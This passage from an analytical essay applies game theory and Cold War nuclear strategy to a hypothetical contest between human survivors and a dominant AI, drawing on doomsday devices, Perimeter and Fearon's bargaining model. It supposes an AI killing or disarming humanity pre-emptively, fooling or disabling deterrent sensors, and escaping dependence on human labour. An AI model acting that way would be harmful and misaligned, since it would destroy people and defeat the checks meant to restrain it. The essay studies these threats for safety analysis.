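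The British lacked what strategists call assurance, a good reason to believe that the danger ends if the target complies. An incumbent that thought people could not restrain their own engineers would have reason to fear those engineers, but also to doubt that a concession would stop them.

Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable, suggests that such threats may be inconsequential, neither giving leverage nor causing escalation. Pauly and McDermott reply that they agree in principle with his reasons for doubt but think the net effect is still unclear. Their mechanisms show that a threat can carry real risk while leaders keep the final decision, but not that the target will notice the risk or give in to it.

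### Why pretending to be mad is different

If irrational people are dangerous to refuse, survivors might pretend to be irrational. Richard Nixon tried this during the Vietnam War. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war, and called this his madman theory. In October 1969, eighteen bombers with thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned at the last minute and circled nearby. Nixon also told Kissinger to shake his head and tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control.

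North Vietnam did not give in. Nguyen Co Thach, one of its senior diplomats, later explained that Nixon wanted to seem unpredictable, but his threats kept getting weaker as American troops gradually left. His act convinced the North Vietnamese that he was calculating. Survivors who raged about extinction while their last working chips wore out would also struggle to be believed.

Pauly and McDermott separate this strategy from their own second mechanism. Nixon was trying to manage what others believed about his self-control, whereas their mechanism is an actual weakness in self-control. They think Nixon's heavy drinking probably left him with less control of himself than either he or the North Vietnamese believed.

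A leader who convinces the target that he is mad faces the problem of assurance again, because the target may expect him to attack whether or not it complies. The survivors would have to seem reckless enough to build a rival AI after a refusal, yet steady enough to stop after a concession.

An AI stronger than humanity would also be hard to bluff. In *Moral paradoxes of nuclear deterrence*, the philosopher Kavka thought that bluffing was generally a promising way to deter a wrongdoer, but he made exceptions for cases where the defender is a poor liar or a group that has to decide collectively, or where the wrongdoer is shrewd and knows the defender well. All of these could easily apply to survivors at once. They would have to agree on the bluff among many people, and an incumbent AI with long experience of human behaviour might recognise it. But if one more humiliation really would make them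 release a rival, an incumbent that knew them well would also be more likely to recognise that the threat was real.

### If nobody would be left

Most Cold War planners expected an all-out nuclear war to leave survivors, if only in countries far from the fighting. A rival AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to rebuild. This is a further reason to doubt the threat, because if the people making it care about later generations, they would lose much more than their own lives by carrying it out.

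The earlier calculation counted only the people now alive. With life under a concession (C) at 100, life after standing down (R) at 60 and extinction at 0, they would accept a risk of up to 40%. Now let F be the value of all later lives on the same scale, and assume for the moment that those lives go equally well whichever way the dispute ends. Winning is then worth C + F and standing down is worth R + F, so the highest acceptable risk is

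(C − R) / (C + F).

If someone counted nine later generations, each living as well as people would under a concession, F would equal 900 and the acceptable risk would fall from 40% to 4%. In the same example, the incumbent conceded only if the risk was above 4%, so no workable threat would remain. Nine generations is little more than two centuries, and anyone who counted a longer future would accept even less risk.

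The result changes if the dispute also decides how those later generations live.

| What the next nine generations inherit if people stand down | Highest risk people should accept |
|---|---|
| A life as good as under a concession (100 each) | 4% |
| The same reduced life as people today (60 each) | 40% |
| Nothing, because the incumbent eventually kills everyone | 94% |

In the second row, a concession would benefit every generation in the same proportion, so the limit returns to its original value. In the third row, standing down saves only the 60 points for people now alive, while winning is worth 1,000. The objection from extinction is therefore strong when people expect a tolerable coexistence to last. If they expect the incumbent to wipe them out later, the same concern for the future gives them a reason to gamble, provided they trust the concession to protect their descendants.

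These limits also describe what people should accept if they give every generation full weight, but the incumbent has to predict what their leaders would actually do. Pauly and McDermott mention psychic numbing, a tendency to become relatively less sensitive to suffering as the number of victims grows. This would make the difference between extinction and a smaller disaster feel smaller than it is. Impatience could have a similar effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2025 analysis by Growiec and Prettner, who found that a higher extinction risk makes individuals more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

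If leaders gave each generation half the weight of the one before, the nine later generations in the first row of the table would add about 100 points instead of 900. The leaders would then accept a risk of 20%, and their threat would become believable again because they cared less about the distant future.

### The "suicide region"

Perhaps people would build a dangerous AI whatever they had to lose, because competition would push them into it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formal argument of this kind about two states racing to deploy advanced AI. The first to deploy wins a prize V if its AI turns out to be safe, which has probability π. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer a ruinous loss D. Deploying costs I. When the winner takes the whole prize, the two states can expect:

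- the leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between leading and following. The state prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, but it expects a gain from deploying only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so.

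Suppose the chance of safety is even, the deployment cost is 10 and the ruinous loss is 100. Leading is better than following once the prize exceeds 20, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds 120. With a prize of 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each state tries to lead. If the ruinous loss rises to 1,000, the first threshold stays at 20 and the second rises to 1,020. A greater catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which racing is self-destructive, without discouraging the race.

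The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that decides against a first strike can expect to survive, as long as fear of retaliation also restrains its enemy. It then risks ruin only by attacking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the same figures, but with π as the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, a state would attack only for a prize above 120, or above 1,020 if the loss were 1,000.

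The racing result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys anyway. The paper also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the choice states face before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, although it describes a permanent halt as implausible.

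An incumbent that knew this literature would have little reason to take the survivors' threat more seriously. The model's players are human states, and each expects the other to deploy if it waits, so the prospect of ruin counts against both choices and cancels out. Survivors who stand down after a refusal do not expect anyone else to build the rival instead. For them, the prospect of ruin counts only against building, as it does against a nuclear first strike.

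The states also race because each has a fair chance of getting a safe AI and the prize, whereas survivors are threatening to build an AI that nobody controls. With the figures above, if the chance of a safe AI fell from 50% to 5%, the prize would have to exceed 200 instead of 20 to make leading worthwhile. If the chance were zero, no prize would be large enough. People have already built one AI they could not control, the incumbent, but its builders presumably hoped to benefit from it. Their recklessness is therefore weak evidence that people would build another with no such hope.

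The cancellation could return if people thought they were doomed anyway. In the original tree, they would build the rival if standing down were worth less than 3 to them. A 90% chance of extinction after standing down would cut its value from 20 to 2.

It could also return if the survivors split into several groups that each expected another to build an AI first. The paper shows that a state which thinks its safety methods are better than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry, and that this reason grows with the size of the disaster it fears. Groups of survivors could fall into the same race if each hoped that its own AI might be controllable. The incumbent would then have good reason to expect a rival AI, but little reason to concede anything to any one group, because the others would keep building.

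## The case for taking the decision out of human hands

People who expect to back down after a refusal could try to give up that option in advance. A doomsday device is a machine that automatically causes mutual destruction when a set condition occurs. In the first tree, a device that began building the rival after any refusal would remove the branch on which people back down. The incumbent would then get 95 by conceding and 50 by refusing, so it would concede. Powell's objection that somebody must choose the fatal step would no longer apply.

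People would still have to choose to switch the device on, but they would do so before the incumbent had refused, while they could still hope the threat would work. If the incumbent refuses with probability P, switching the device on is worth 60 × (1 − P) + 3 × P. That beats the 20 they get without a device as long as P is below about 70%, so people might install a device they would never be willing to trigger by hand. If life without a concession were worth 57 instead of 20, P would have to be below about 5% for the device to be worth switching on.

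### Schelling's black box

In Schelling's black box, a daily spin of a roulette wheel determines whether a war starts. The box's owner tells the Russians the odds on each spin and demonstrates that the box will run until they comply and that he cannot stop it. He therefore never has to claim that he would choose war.

In a footnote, Schelling suggests that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is. If the owner could switch it off, the Russians might hold out to see whether he lost his nerve, and the wheel would keep spinning while they waited. In the earlier example, the total risk was about 2% if the target gave in at once and took two weeks to comply, but it would be about 14% if the target first spent three months testing the owner's nerve.

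His more realistic example is only partly automatic. A European country with a few nuclear weapons wants Soviet troops out of Hungary, but nobody believes its threat to attack. So it sends one nuclear-armed missile a day over the Soviet Union, with a device that detonates the weapon at a random point along the way unless the Russians shoot the missile down first. Every flight adds to the risk of a war that neither side wants. But someone has to launch the next day's missile, so the Russians can still hope that the country will stop.

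### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a more extreme device in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In the passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he supposes that $10 billion would buy a machine able to destroy all human life. Its owner buries it thousands of feet underground and connects it to a computer, which is linked to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode there, the computer sets off the machine.

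Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, as Wohlstetter (2010) records in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his work. A doomsday machine is plainly frightening and inexorable. Ellsberg recalls in *Omnicide* that Kahn also thought it would be relatively cheap, since it could stay in its owner's territory and would need no missiles. In an extract in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, Kahn grants that it would give deterrence the best chance of working, partly by minimising accidents and miscalculations.

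Kahn rejected the Doomsday Machine because it lacks the sixth property, control. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people too automatically, and nobody could intervene. Giving a human the trigger would not satisfy him either, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions amounting to surrender. He also noticed that practical men preferred being killed by the enemy to being killed by their own equipment.

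Kahn thought the superpowers were uninterested in doomsday machines partly because both had a great deal to lose. He expected that some future nation might have advanced weapons and be desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything. Survivors confined to land that an incumbent AI had not yet needed could easily be that desperate, so they might be more willing to build such a device. Kahn's point about failure still applies to them, since a device that went off by mistake would kill them however little they had.

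Kahn also considered a version of the machine for lesser provocations, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its owner publishes a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer blows up the world if it detects a violation. Survivors could write a similar code for the incumbent, covering fields and water sources as well as massacres. The code might deter salami tactics, but the incumbent could search it for gaps, and a mistake about a minor violation, such as who diverted a stream, might end the world.

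Kahn himself objected that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that each code would probably begin by forbidding the other side's machine. Ellsberg, by contrast, thinks one side's doomsday machine gives the other no tangible reason to have one, although he considers two on alert against each other far more dangerous than one. An incumbent that can already destroy humanity would gain little destructive power from a machine of its own, but it might still want to commit itself to attacking anyone who built one.

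### The Soviet system called Perimeter

The nearest thing to a real doomsday device is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that it came into service in 1985 and lay dormant unless a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they indicated one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff, the military high command. If it did, and some time passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, whether a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. Special rockets would then radio the launch order to the surviving missiles.

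Accounts differ on how much discretion the people in the bunker had. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build the system, told Thompson that they *could* launch but did not have to, and that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), which draws on interviews with people who had designed and operated Perimeter, describes a small team carrying out mechanical procedures while everything else ran automatically. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says it is unknown how much autonomy the operators had. But he reports that the Soviet leadership discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, that the idea got too little support, and that the system was never operated that way.

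A device of this kind can retaliate even if people are unwilling to or are dead. Perimeter mainly addressed the second problem, since its designers feared a sudden strike on the leadership. Survivors facing an incumbent AI would have both problems. If the incumbent were about to kill everyone, people would have little to lose and might gladly start building the rival, but they might not live long enough to do it.

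In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which borrowed the idea of a doomsday machine from Kahn, the Soviet Union has just installed one without telling anybody. A rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and the Soviet ambassador reveals the machine too late. Strangelove points out that a secret doomsday machine is useless, and the ambassador explains that it was due to be announced on Monday. At least one Soviet official made the same point in earnest. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department. Belyakov complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation was getting too little attention, and added in brackets that the adversary should be notified.

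The Soviets nevertheless kept Perimeter secret. According to Thompson, this was partly because they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it. Yarynich and another former official also told him that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet leadership. Leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait when an ambiguous signal appeared on the radar, instead of launching for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. Similarly, a secret device could make survivors' engineers less likely to release an unfinished system at the first rumour of a raid. It would not deter the incumbent, however, because the incumbent would not know about it.

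### A device that would build a rival AI

Suppose survivors set up a standing arrangement that would begin building a rival AI if the incumbent attacked them. The table applies Kahn's six properties to it.

| Property | Kahn's machine | A device that would build a rival AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Kills everyone | Only if the incumbent expects the rival to be strong |
| Inexorable | Acts at once | Needs time, power and working hardware |
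| Persuasive | Uses a known type of weapon | Relies on an AI that does not yet exist |
| Cheap | About $10 billion | Ties up scarce chips and electricity |
| Not prone to accidents | Yes, in Kahn's view, apart from coding errors | Must recognise an attack by an opponent cleverer than its designers |
| Controllable | No | Perhaps at first, but not once the rival is loose |

The worst mismatch is in the second row. A bomb goes off in an instant, but a powerful AI takes much longer to build, and after a massacre nobody would be left to repair a broken power line during that time. The incumbent could use the delay to find the site and shut it down. Doing more of the work beforehand would shorten the delay, but people would then live every day beside an almost finished rival. The incumbent might also attack before the device was ready.

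The incumbent would also have to believe that the device existed and would work. Schelling noted that the evidence that proves a threat is real may also help the other side defeat it. Proving to an enemy that a weapon can beat his defences, for example, may reveal enough about it for him to prepare better ones. If survivors showed the incumbent their device, it would learn what to destroy. If they kept the details secret, it might conclude that the device didn't exist or wouldn't work. Had the Soviet Union announced Perimeter, the Americans would not have doubted that it could work, because they already knew that Soviet missiles could reach them.

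### Blinding or fooling the trigger

An incumbent that believed in the device could still try to disable or deceive its trigger. If the device acted only when its sensors detected an attack, the incumbent could disconnect them, or feed them signals of ordinary village life while it killed the villagers. If the device instead treated silence from its sensors as an attack, disconnecting them would trigger it, but so might a storm or a worn-out cable. Perimeter reduced the risk of such false alarms by requiring signs of a nuclear explosion as well as the loss of contact with the General Staff. But an incumbent AI might attack with disease or hunger, neither of which produces a signal as distinctive as a nuclear blast.

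Someone on the human side might also fake an attack to trigger the device. A small group that wanted revenge, or believed it could control the rival AI, would need only a convincing fake, even if everyone else wanted peace.

Schelling's model shows how much risk of false alarm people could tolerate. He considers a watchdog that is more likely to bite innocent passers-by the more likely it is to bite intruders. Let π be the probability that the device acts if the target defies the threat, and let α × π be the probability that it acts even though the target has complied. If compliance is worth 1 to the threatener and disaster costs Y, the threat is worth

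1 − α × π × (1 + Y)

The threat is worth making only if this is above zero. If Y is 19, as in the earlier example, α × π must be below 5%.

Here α can stand for the chance of a false alarm. If the device always acts on an alarm, π is 1 and α must be below 5%. If it acts on only one alarm in ten, π is 10% and α can be as high as 50%. The target in the earlier example complied once π was slightly above 10%, so a device that acts on one alarm in ten would be about strong enough to deter and far safer to own.

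A standing device has to work for as long as people need protection. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% each year, the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 26%. A device that acts on every alarm would therefore carry a 26% risk of disaster even if the incumbent never attacked. If it acted on one alarm in ten, the risk would be about 3%.

Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. RAND nevertheless treats Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war. Survivors working with salvaged equipment would find it harder to meet the Soviet standard, and they could hardly test their sensors against a realistic attack by the incumbent. Wohlstetter recounts that most people, when asked to choose between an invulnerable force with a 1% risk of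 accidental war and a force safe from accidents but open to a clever attack, chose the second, even though it might fail to deter.

False alarms would also weaken the incumbent's reason to comply. If the rival would destroy half the incumbent's output, a 26% risk of a false alarm over thirty years is an expected loss of 13%, even if the incumbent never harms the survivors. The incumbent might help the survivors build more reliable sensors, but it might also decide that it could not tolerate the device.

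### Certain or probable destruction

A device that acts with a set probability would lessen this drawback. If the incumbent has 2% of its output at stake and would lose 50% to a rival, as before, any chance above 4% should deter it, so making the device certain to act would add unnecessary danger. Kahn thought that nations, unlike criminals, might be deterred better by a small risk of utter destruction than by the certainty of lesser damage.

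A certain threat has the one advantage of being easier to demonstrate than a random one. The incumbent could inspect a device and see that a particular alarm always sets it off. Survivors who announced a 5% chance that the device would act would have to prove that the odds were real. They would have an obvious motive to cheat, because the safest device for them would be one that the incumbent believed was random but that never acted.

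In compellence, a genuine device would also look more likely to be fake the longer it ran without disaster. Suppose survivors switch on a box with a stated 1% daily risk, and the incumbent thinks there is an even chance they have rigged it to do nothing. A genuine box would get through a hundred days without disaster about 37% of the time, and a rigged one always would. After a hundred quiet days, the incumbent should think it about 73% likely that the box is rigged. Schelling's point about Russian roulette holds only if the players know the gun is loaded. In his black box example, he avoids this problem by assuming that the owner can demonstrate the odds to the Russians.

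### Stopping after the incumbent complies

A purely deterrent device stays idle unless the incumbent attacks, so there is nothing to stop. If the device is compellent, the assurance that it will stop depends on somebody or something establishing that the incumbent has complied.

If people can tell the device that the incumbent has complied, they can also say so falsely to save themselves. The incumbent would then have reason to wait for them to lose their nerve, which the device was supposed to prevent. If the device relies on its own sensors instead, the incumbent might be able to fool them, or a fault might keep the device running after the incumbent had done everything people asked. The incumbent would have less reason to comply if it expected such a fault.

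As Thompson describes it, Perimeter was a compromise. Leaders decided whether to activate it, and people kept the decision to retaliate as long as the General Staff could still communicate. Survivors could likewise build a device that acted only when no human authority was left to cancel it. They could then call off a false alarm, and the device might still deter an attempt to exterminate them. It would not help them recover a power station or defend a field, because their leaders would still be alive to cancel it and would prefer to back down. The incumbent might also have the device cancelled by capturing and coercing the leaders or by imitating their voices.

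### Proposals for mutual destruction between people and AI

In an online discussion, one person proposed stationing a few astronauts on an asteroid with no regular contact with Earth. If they saw the lights on Earth go out, they would send back a projectile of "gray goo", hypothetical machines that copy themselves and consume everything around them. This would stop the AI from achieving whatever it had killed people for. The proposer reasoned that the threat of mutual destruction had kept humans in check and should work even better on a more rational agent.

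A critic replied that the AI could discover what the trigger was and keep the lights on. Another objection was that an AI able to threaten everyone on Earth could probably defeat the mechanism too. The proposer then suggested building ten different mechanisms, so that the AI might find it simpler to finish its task without killing anybody. The critic answered that this replaced one risk with another, because a mechanism might go off by accident.

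Adding more mechanisms makes the threat harder to disable but also raises the risk of an accident. If each of ten mechanisms has a 30% chance of surviving the AI's attempts to disable it, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one survives. But if each also has a 1% chance a year of going off by accident, the total risk of an accident is almost 10% a year. The 97% figure is less reliable than the accident figure, since an AI that found a flaw common to all ten designs could disable them together.

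The proposer also conceded that an AI that expects people to interrupt its task sooner or later may prefer to take its chances against all ten mechanisms. A threat of destruction adds little in that case, because the AI already expects to lose what it values if it leaves people alone. For the threat to deter it, the AI would have to be confident that people would let it continue its task.

### Keeping an AI dependent on human labour

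Another forum contributor suggested making sure that an advanced AI could not survive without people. This is already roughly true, since the power stations and data centres that AI systems need would eventually stop working if humanity vanished tomorrow. The contributor proposed preserving this dependence by delaying the handover of critical infrastructure, securing the supply of AI chips, and perhaps designing data centres that need human intervention to operate.

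Under this arrangement, an AI that killed everyone would lose its workforce and then its electricity, without anyone having to decide to retaliate or any sensor having to detect an attack. The contributor compares this to holding a grenade without its safety pin and argues that it might be less prone to miscalculation than nuclear deterrence, which relies on the victim to strike back. It would also be more reassuring than a doomsday device, since an AI that left people alone would have nothing to fear from a false alarm. The contributor admits to still having to explain how to stop an AI from getting around its dependence on people.

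The protection also covers only as many people as the AI needs. If a million technicians could run everything, the AI would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to spare anyone else or to let the technicians live as they wished. To win better terms, the technicians would have to threaten a strike, and the AI would again consider whether they would go through with it. They could survive a strike, so the threat would be easier to believe than a threat to build a rival AI.

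An AI that wanted to escape this constraint would have a strong reason to build machines that could replace its human workers. The incumbent in the scenario is already close to full independence, so people would have needed to set up this kind of deterrent before they lost control of the infrastructure.

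## The case that the threat invites a first strike

The incumbent could attack people before they build a rival, rather than concede or live with the risk of one. Strategists call this a first strike, an attack meant to disarm an opponent before it can act. If threatening to build a rival provokes a first strike, people would do better not to make the threat.

### Soares's argument and the replies

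In his essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them anyway, because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun. It would also have a second reason to kill them. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people alone could not. Soares expects killing everyone to be easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure robust against whatever people built next. In a footnote, he adds that it would also be much easier than monitoring people closely enough to stop every secret project while they tried to outwit the monitors.

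This argument applies even if people make no threat, because survivors with chips and engineers would be dangerous to the incumbent anyway. But a threat would probably make an attack more likely, because the incumbent would learn that the survivors were thinking of building a rival.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied beneath the essay that a powerful AI would need almost no resources to guard against people. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would therefore matter more than the resources and risk involved. He still thought an AI takeover had something like a 50% chance of killing billions, partly because a weak AI might have no other way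 to be sure that people were not a threat.

Another commenter, responding to Soares's footnote, argued that several superintelligent AI police officers for every living person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, and that the AI would already have the same technology everywhere else. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so if the police guarding five million survivors used as much power as the survivors' bodies, they would need 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

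Soares replied to Christiano that he had not thought much about the question and that the essay only collected basic points. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he did not count it as survival if the AI replaced people with an optimised copy.

The two sides disagree about whether the incumbent would let people live, but on either view people have little to bargain with. If the incumbent can't easily guard against a rival, it has a reason to kill the people who could build one. If it can, it can let them live and ignore their threats. The survivors' threat works only if killing them or guarding against a rival would leave the incumbent worse off than meeting their demands.

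### The most that people could extract

The earlier payoff model can include this third option. Let k be the fraction of its potential output that the incumbent loses by disarming people, whether it kills them or polices them. It now compares three costs:

- conceding: w
- bearing the risk: p × L, the chance of a rival times the damage it would do
- disarming: k

It chooses the smallest. People therefore cannot extract a concession larger than k, however frightening their threat is.

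Suppose people demand 2% of the incumbent's output and threaten to create a 10% risk of a rival that would destroy half of it. The incumbent's expected loss from the threat is 5% of its output, so in the earlier model it would concede. But if disarming people would use only 1% of its output, it will do that instead. Raising the risk to 40% would increase the expected loss to 20%, but the incumbent would still disarm them.

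The threat itself can provoke a first strike. Suppose the incumbent thinks there is only a 1% chance that people will build a rival on their own initiative, which gives it an expected loss of 0.5%. Disarming them would lose it 1%, so it does better to leave them alone. Once they threaten a 10% risk, disarming them becomes worthwhile unless meeting their demand would lose the incumbent less than 1%.

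Even a small demand may be too large if the incumbent expects more to follow. A concession leaves people with their chips, so they could return with the same threat next year. The incumbent would lose less by granting two demands of 0.4% each than by disarming people, but it would lose more by granting three. If it expected a third demand, it would attack when it heard the first.

People can raise k by making an attack less likely to succeed, because the cost of disarming them includes the chance that the attack fails and they complete a rival in response. After an attack they would have little left to lose, so the earlier doubts about whether they would build the rival mostly disappear. The table assumes that the attack itself costs 0.5% of the incumbent's output and that the other figures stay the same.

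| Chance that the attack fails and a rival follows | Total cost of disarming (k) | Cheapest response to a 2% demand | Most people could extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Disarm | 1% |
| 5% | 3% | Concede | 3% |
| 20% | 10.5% | Concede | 5% |

In the last row, the incumbent would lose so much by disarming the survivors that this option no longer affects the limit, and the 5% loss from bearing the risk sets it instead. Hidden or automatic means of building a rival help survivors mainly by moving them down this table. But the incumbent has to believe an attack might fail. If it wrongly thought it had found every chip, it would attack, and both sides would suffer.

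### How low the limit could be

With Christiano's figures, the limit is close to zero. If guarding against people uses a trillionth of the incumbent's resources and leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of a rival that would destroy half of those resources, the expected loss from the remaining risk is five parts in ten billion. That is 500 times what the guarding uses, so k is also about five parts in ten billion. Christiano thinks both of his figures are too high, so the true limit would be lower.

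That is close to the share of sunlight that reaches Earth. If the incumbent enclosed the sun to collect its energy, it would have to let through about 4.5 parts in ten billion to keep Earth as bright as it is now (the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of its orbit). Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that AIs that preserved Earth while expanding their industry would probably lose less than one part in a billion of the resources they could eventually reach, mainly because of the delay.

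These fractions refer to different totals, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an incumbent at that stage might give up about as little by leaving Earth alone as by disarming the people on it. People could then live comfortably on a tiny concession, since even a trillionth of the sun's output is about twenty times as much energy as humanity uses today.

An incumbent still confined to Earth would be much less generous. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and five parts in ten billion would be about $50,000. His estimate was for a more advanced civilisation, so policing people would probably take a larger fraction of this incumbent's resources. In the example of the 500-megawatt police force, k would be about 0.014% of the electricity the world now generates. The survivors could extract at most the power the police would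 use, which is 100 watts per survivor, enough to run a few light bulbs.

An AI may not spare Earth even if doing so would take only a small share of its resources. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. An AI that slightly preferred to keep Earth intact might likewise prefer the galaxy by far. The author replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up that much, which he thought was a natural kind of motivation, though not a guaranteed one.

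An incumbent AI that doesn't care about people will kill them if that takes even slightly fewer resources than sparing them, regardless of how much either takes. If it cares about them a little, it may spend resources on policing them instead, but this protects their lives without making their threat any stronger.

People would have more leverage against a weaker incumbent, because guarding against them would take more of its resources. But a weaker incumbent would also be more tempted to kill them. Redwood Research notes that an AI without total dominance might exterminate most people to improve its chances of keeping power. But it might also want to spare them for a time to keep human allies. Redwood Research's rough guess is that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people now alive and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction.

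### Why the two sides might fail to agree

If disarming people would take a lot of resources, both sides should prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war explains why they might fight anyway. In the version Goldstein applies to people and AIs, two sides dispute a pot of resources, and if they fight, the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, each can expect 40% of the pot from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Both would do better to accept any division that gives each more than 40%.

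Survivors would be in a weaker position. If they had a 5% chance of winning and war would again destroy 20%, they could expect 4% from fighting and the incumbent 76%. Any deal that gave the survivors between 4% and 24% would then be better for both than war. The 24% is what the incumbent would lose by going to war, so it plays the same role as k. If the incumbent were 99.9% certain to win and war would destroy only 0.1%, the survivors could get at most about 0.2%.

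A deal also requires the two sides to have similar views of who would win. In the example where war destroys 20% of everything, no division is acceptable to both sides if their estimates differ by more than 25 percentage points. If people think they have a 40% chance of winning, they will insist on at least 32%, but an incumbent that puts their chance at 5% will offer at most 24%. In Wei Dai's earlier example, the AI side was 99% sure of winning and people thought they had a 50% chance. War would have to destroy about a third of everything before those two sides could agree.

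Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. People and AIs have never fought a war, so neither side has a record to learn from. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test score into a chance of victory. The two sides may also reason very differently from the same evidence. Each has a motive to bluff, and bluffs work better when neither side knows the other's real strength.

The rival would make these estimates even harder, because it does not exist yet. The survivors might know how many chips they have but not what they could build with them. The incumbent might understand AI training much better but not know how many chips it has missed. If each side based its estimate on what it knew best, the survivors might demand too much and the incumbent might offer too little.

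### The rival as a shift in power

Two sides that agree about their present strength may still fight if they expect the balance to change. In a preventive war, the declining side attacks before the other can overtake it. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He mainly worries that people will become the declining side as AI systems improve. In the survivors' case, the incumbent would be the declining side and a rival AI would be the rising one, so people who threatened to build the rival would be threatening to cause the kind of shift that leads to preventive war.

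Imagine two periods, in each of which the two sides divide one unit of resources. If they fight in the first period, the winner also takes what is available in the second. The incumbent now has a 95% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of the resources in both periods, so attacking at once is worth

0.95 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.52

to it. If it waits until people have built the rival, its chance of winning falls to 30%. The rival could then expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting and would accept nothing less, so the incumbent could keep at most 0.44. Even if people gave it everything in the first period, waiting would be worth only 1.44. It would therefore attack at once, even if people offered to surrender everything they had now.

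The survivors' one advantage over an ordinary rising power is that they can offer not to rise. If the incumbent fully trusted that offer, a small concession would leave it with almost two units, far more than it could get from war.

If the incumbent would lose little by disarming people, it would need to trust their offer a great deal to accept it. Suppose it would lose 1% of its output by conceding, 2% by disarming people, and 50% if people built a rival. A 2% chance that people build the rival anyway adds an expected loss of 1% to the concession, bringing the total to 2%, the same as disarming them. At any higher chance, the incumbent would rather attack. Survivors in several scattered groups would find it very hard to convince the incumbent that the chance was below 2%.

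The survivors could hand over their chips to prove that they had stopped. But carrying out some bargains changes the balance of power, and Goldstein regards such bargains as especially unstable. His examples include the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it, and an off-switch that people might ask an AI to accept. The incumbent would be in danger as long as the survivors kept their chips, but if they gave them up, they would lose the threat that had won them the concession, and the incumbent could take the concession back. Handing over the chips gradually, in return for gradual concessions, might help, but the last batch would raise the same problem.

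The speed of the shift also matters. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational sides may still be able to bargain peacefully during a gradual change in power. He also cites research suggesting that rapid changes make war more likely because they leave little time to find allies or reach an agreement. A rival AI might go from a half-finished training run to a serious opponent within weeks. For the incumbent, the safest time to attack would be well before that, perhaps as soon as people began collecting chips.

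### Fear on both sides

Once people suspect that an attack is coming, they have a reason to build the rival while they still can. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called this kind of problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both might want the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. He may even shoot because he thinks the other is afraid of him.

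With the figures used so far, the incumbent would need much less evidence to attack than people would need to build the rival. If disarming people would reduce the incumbent's output by 1% and a rival would reduce it by 50%, the incumbent should attack once it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that they will build one. In the original tree, people scored 20 by standing down and 3 by building the rival. If an attack would leave them with nothing, waiting is still better than building unless the chance of an attack is above 85%.

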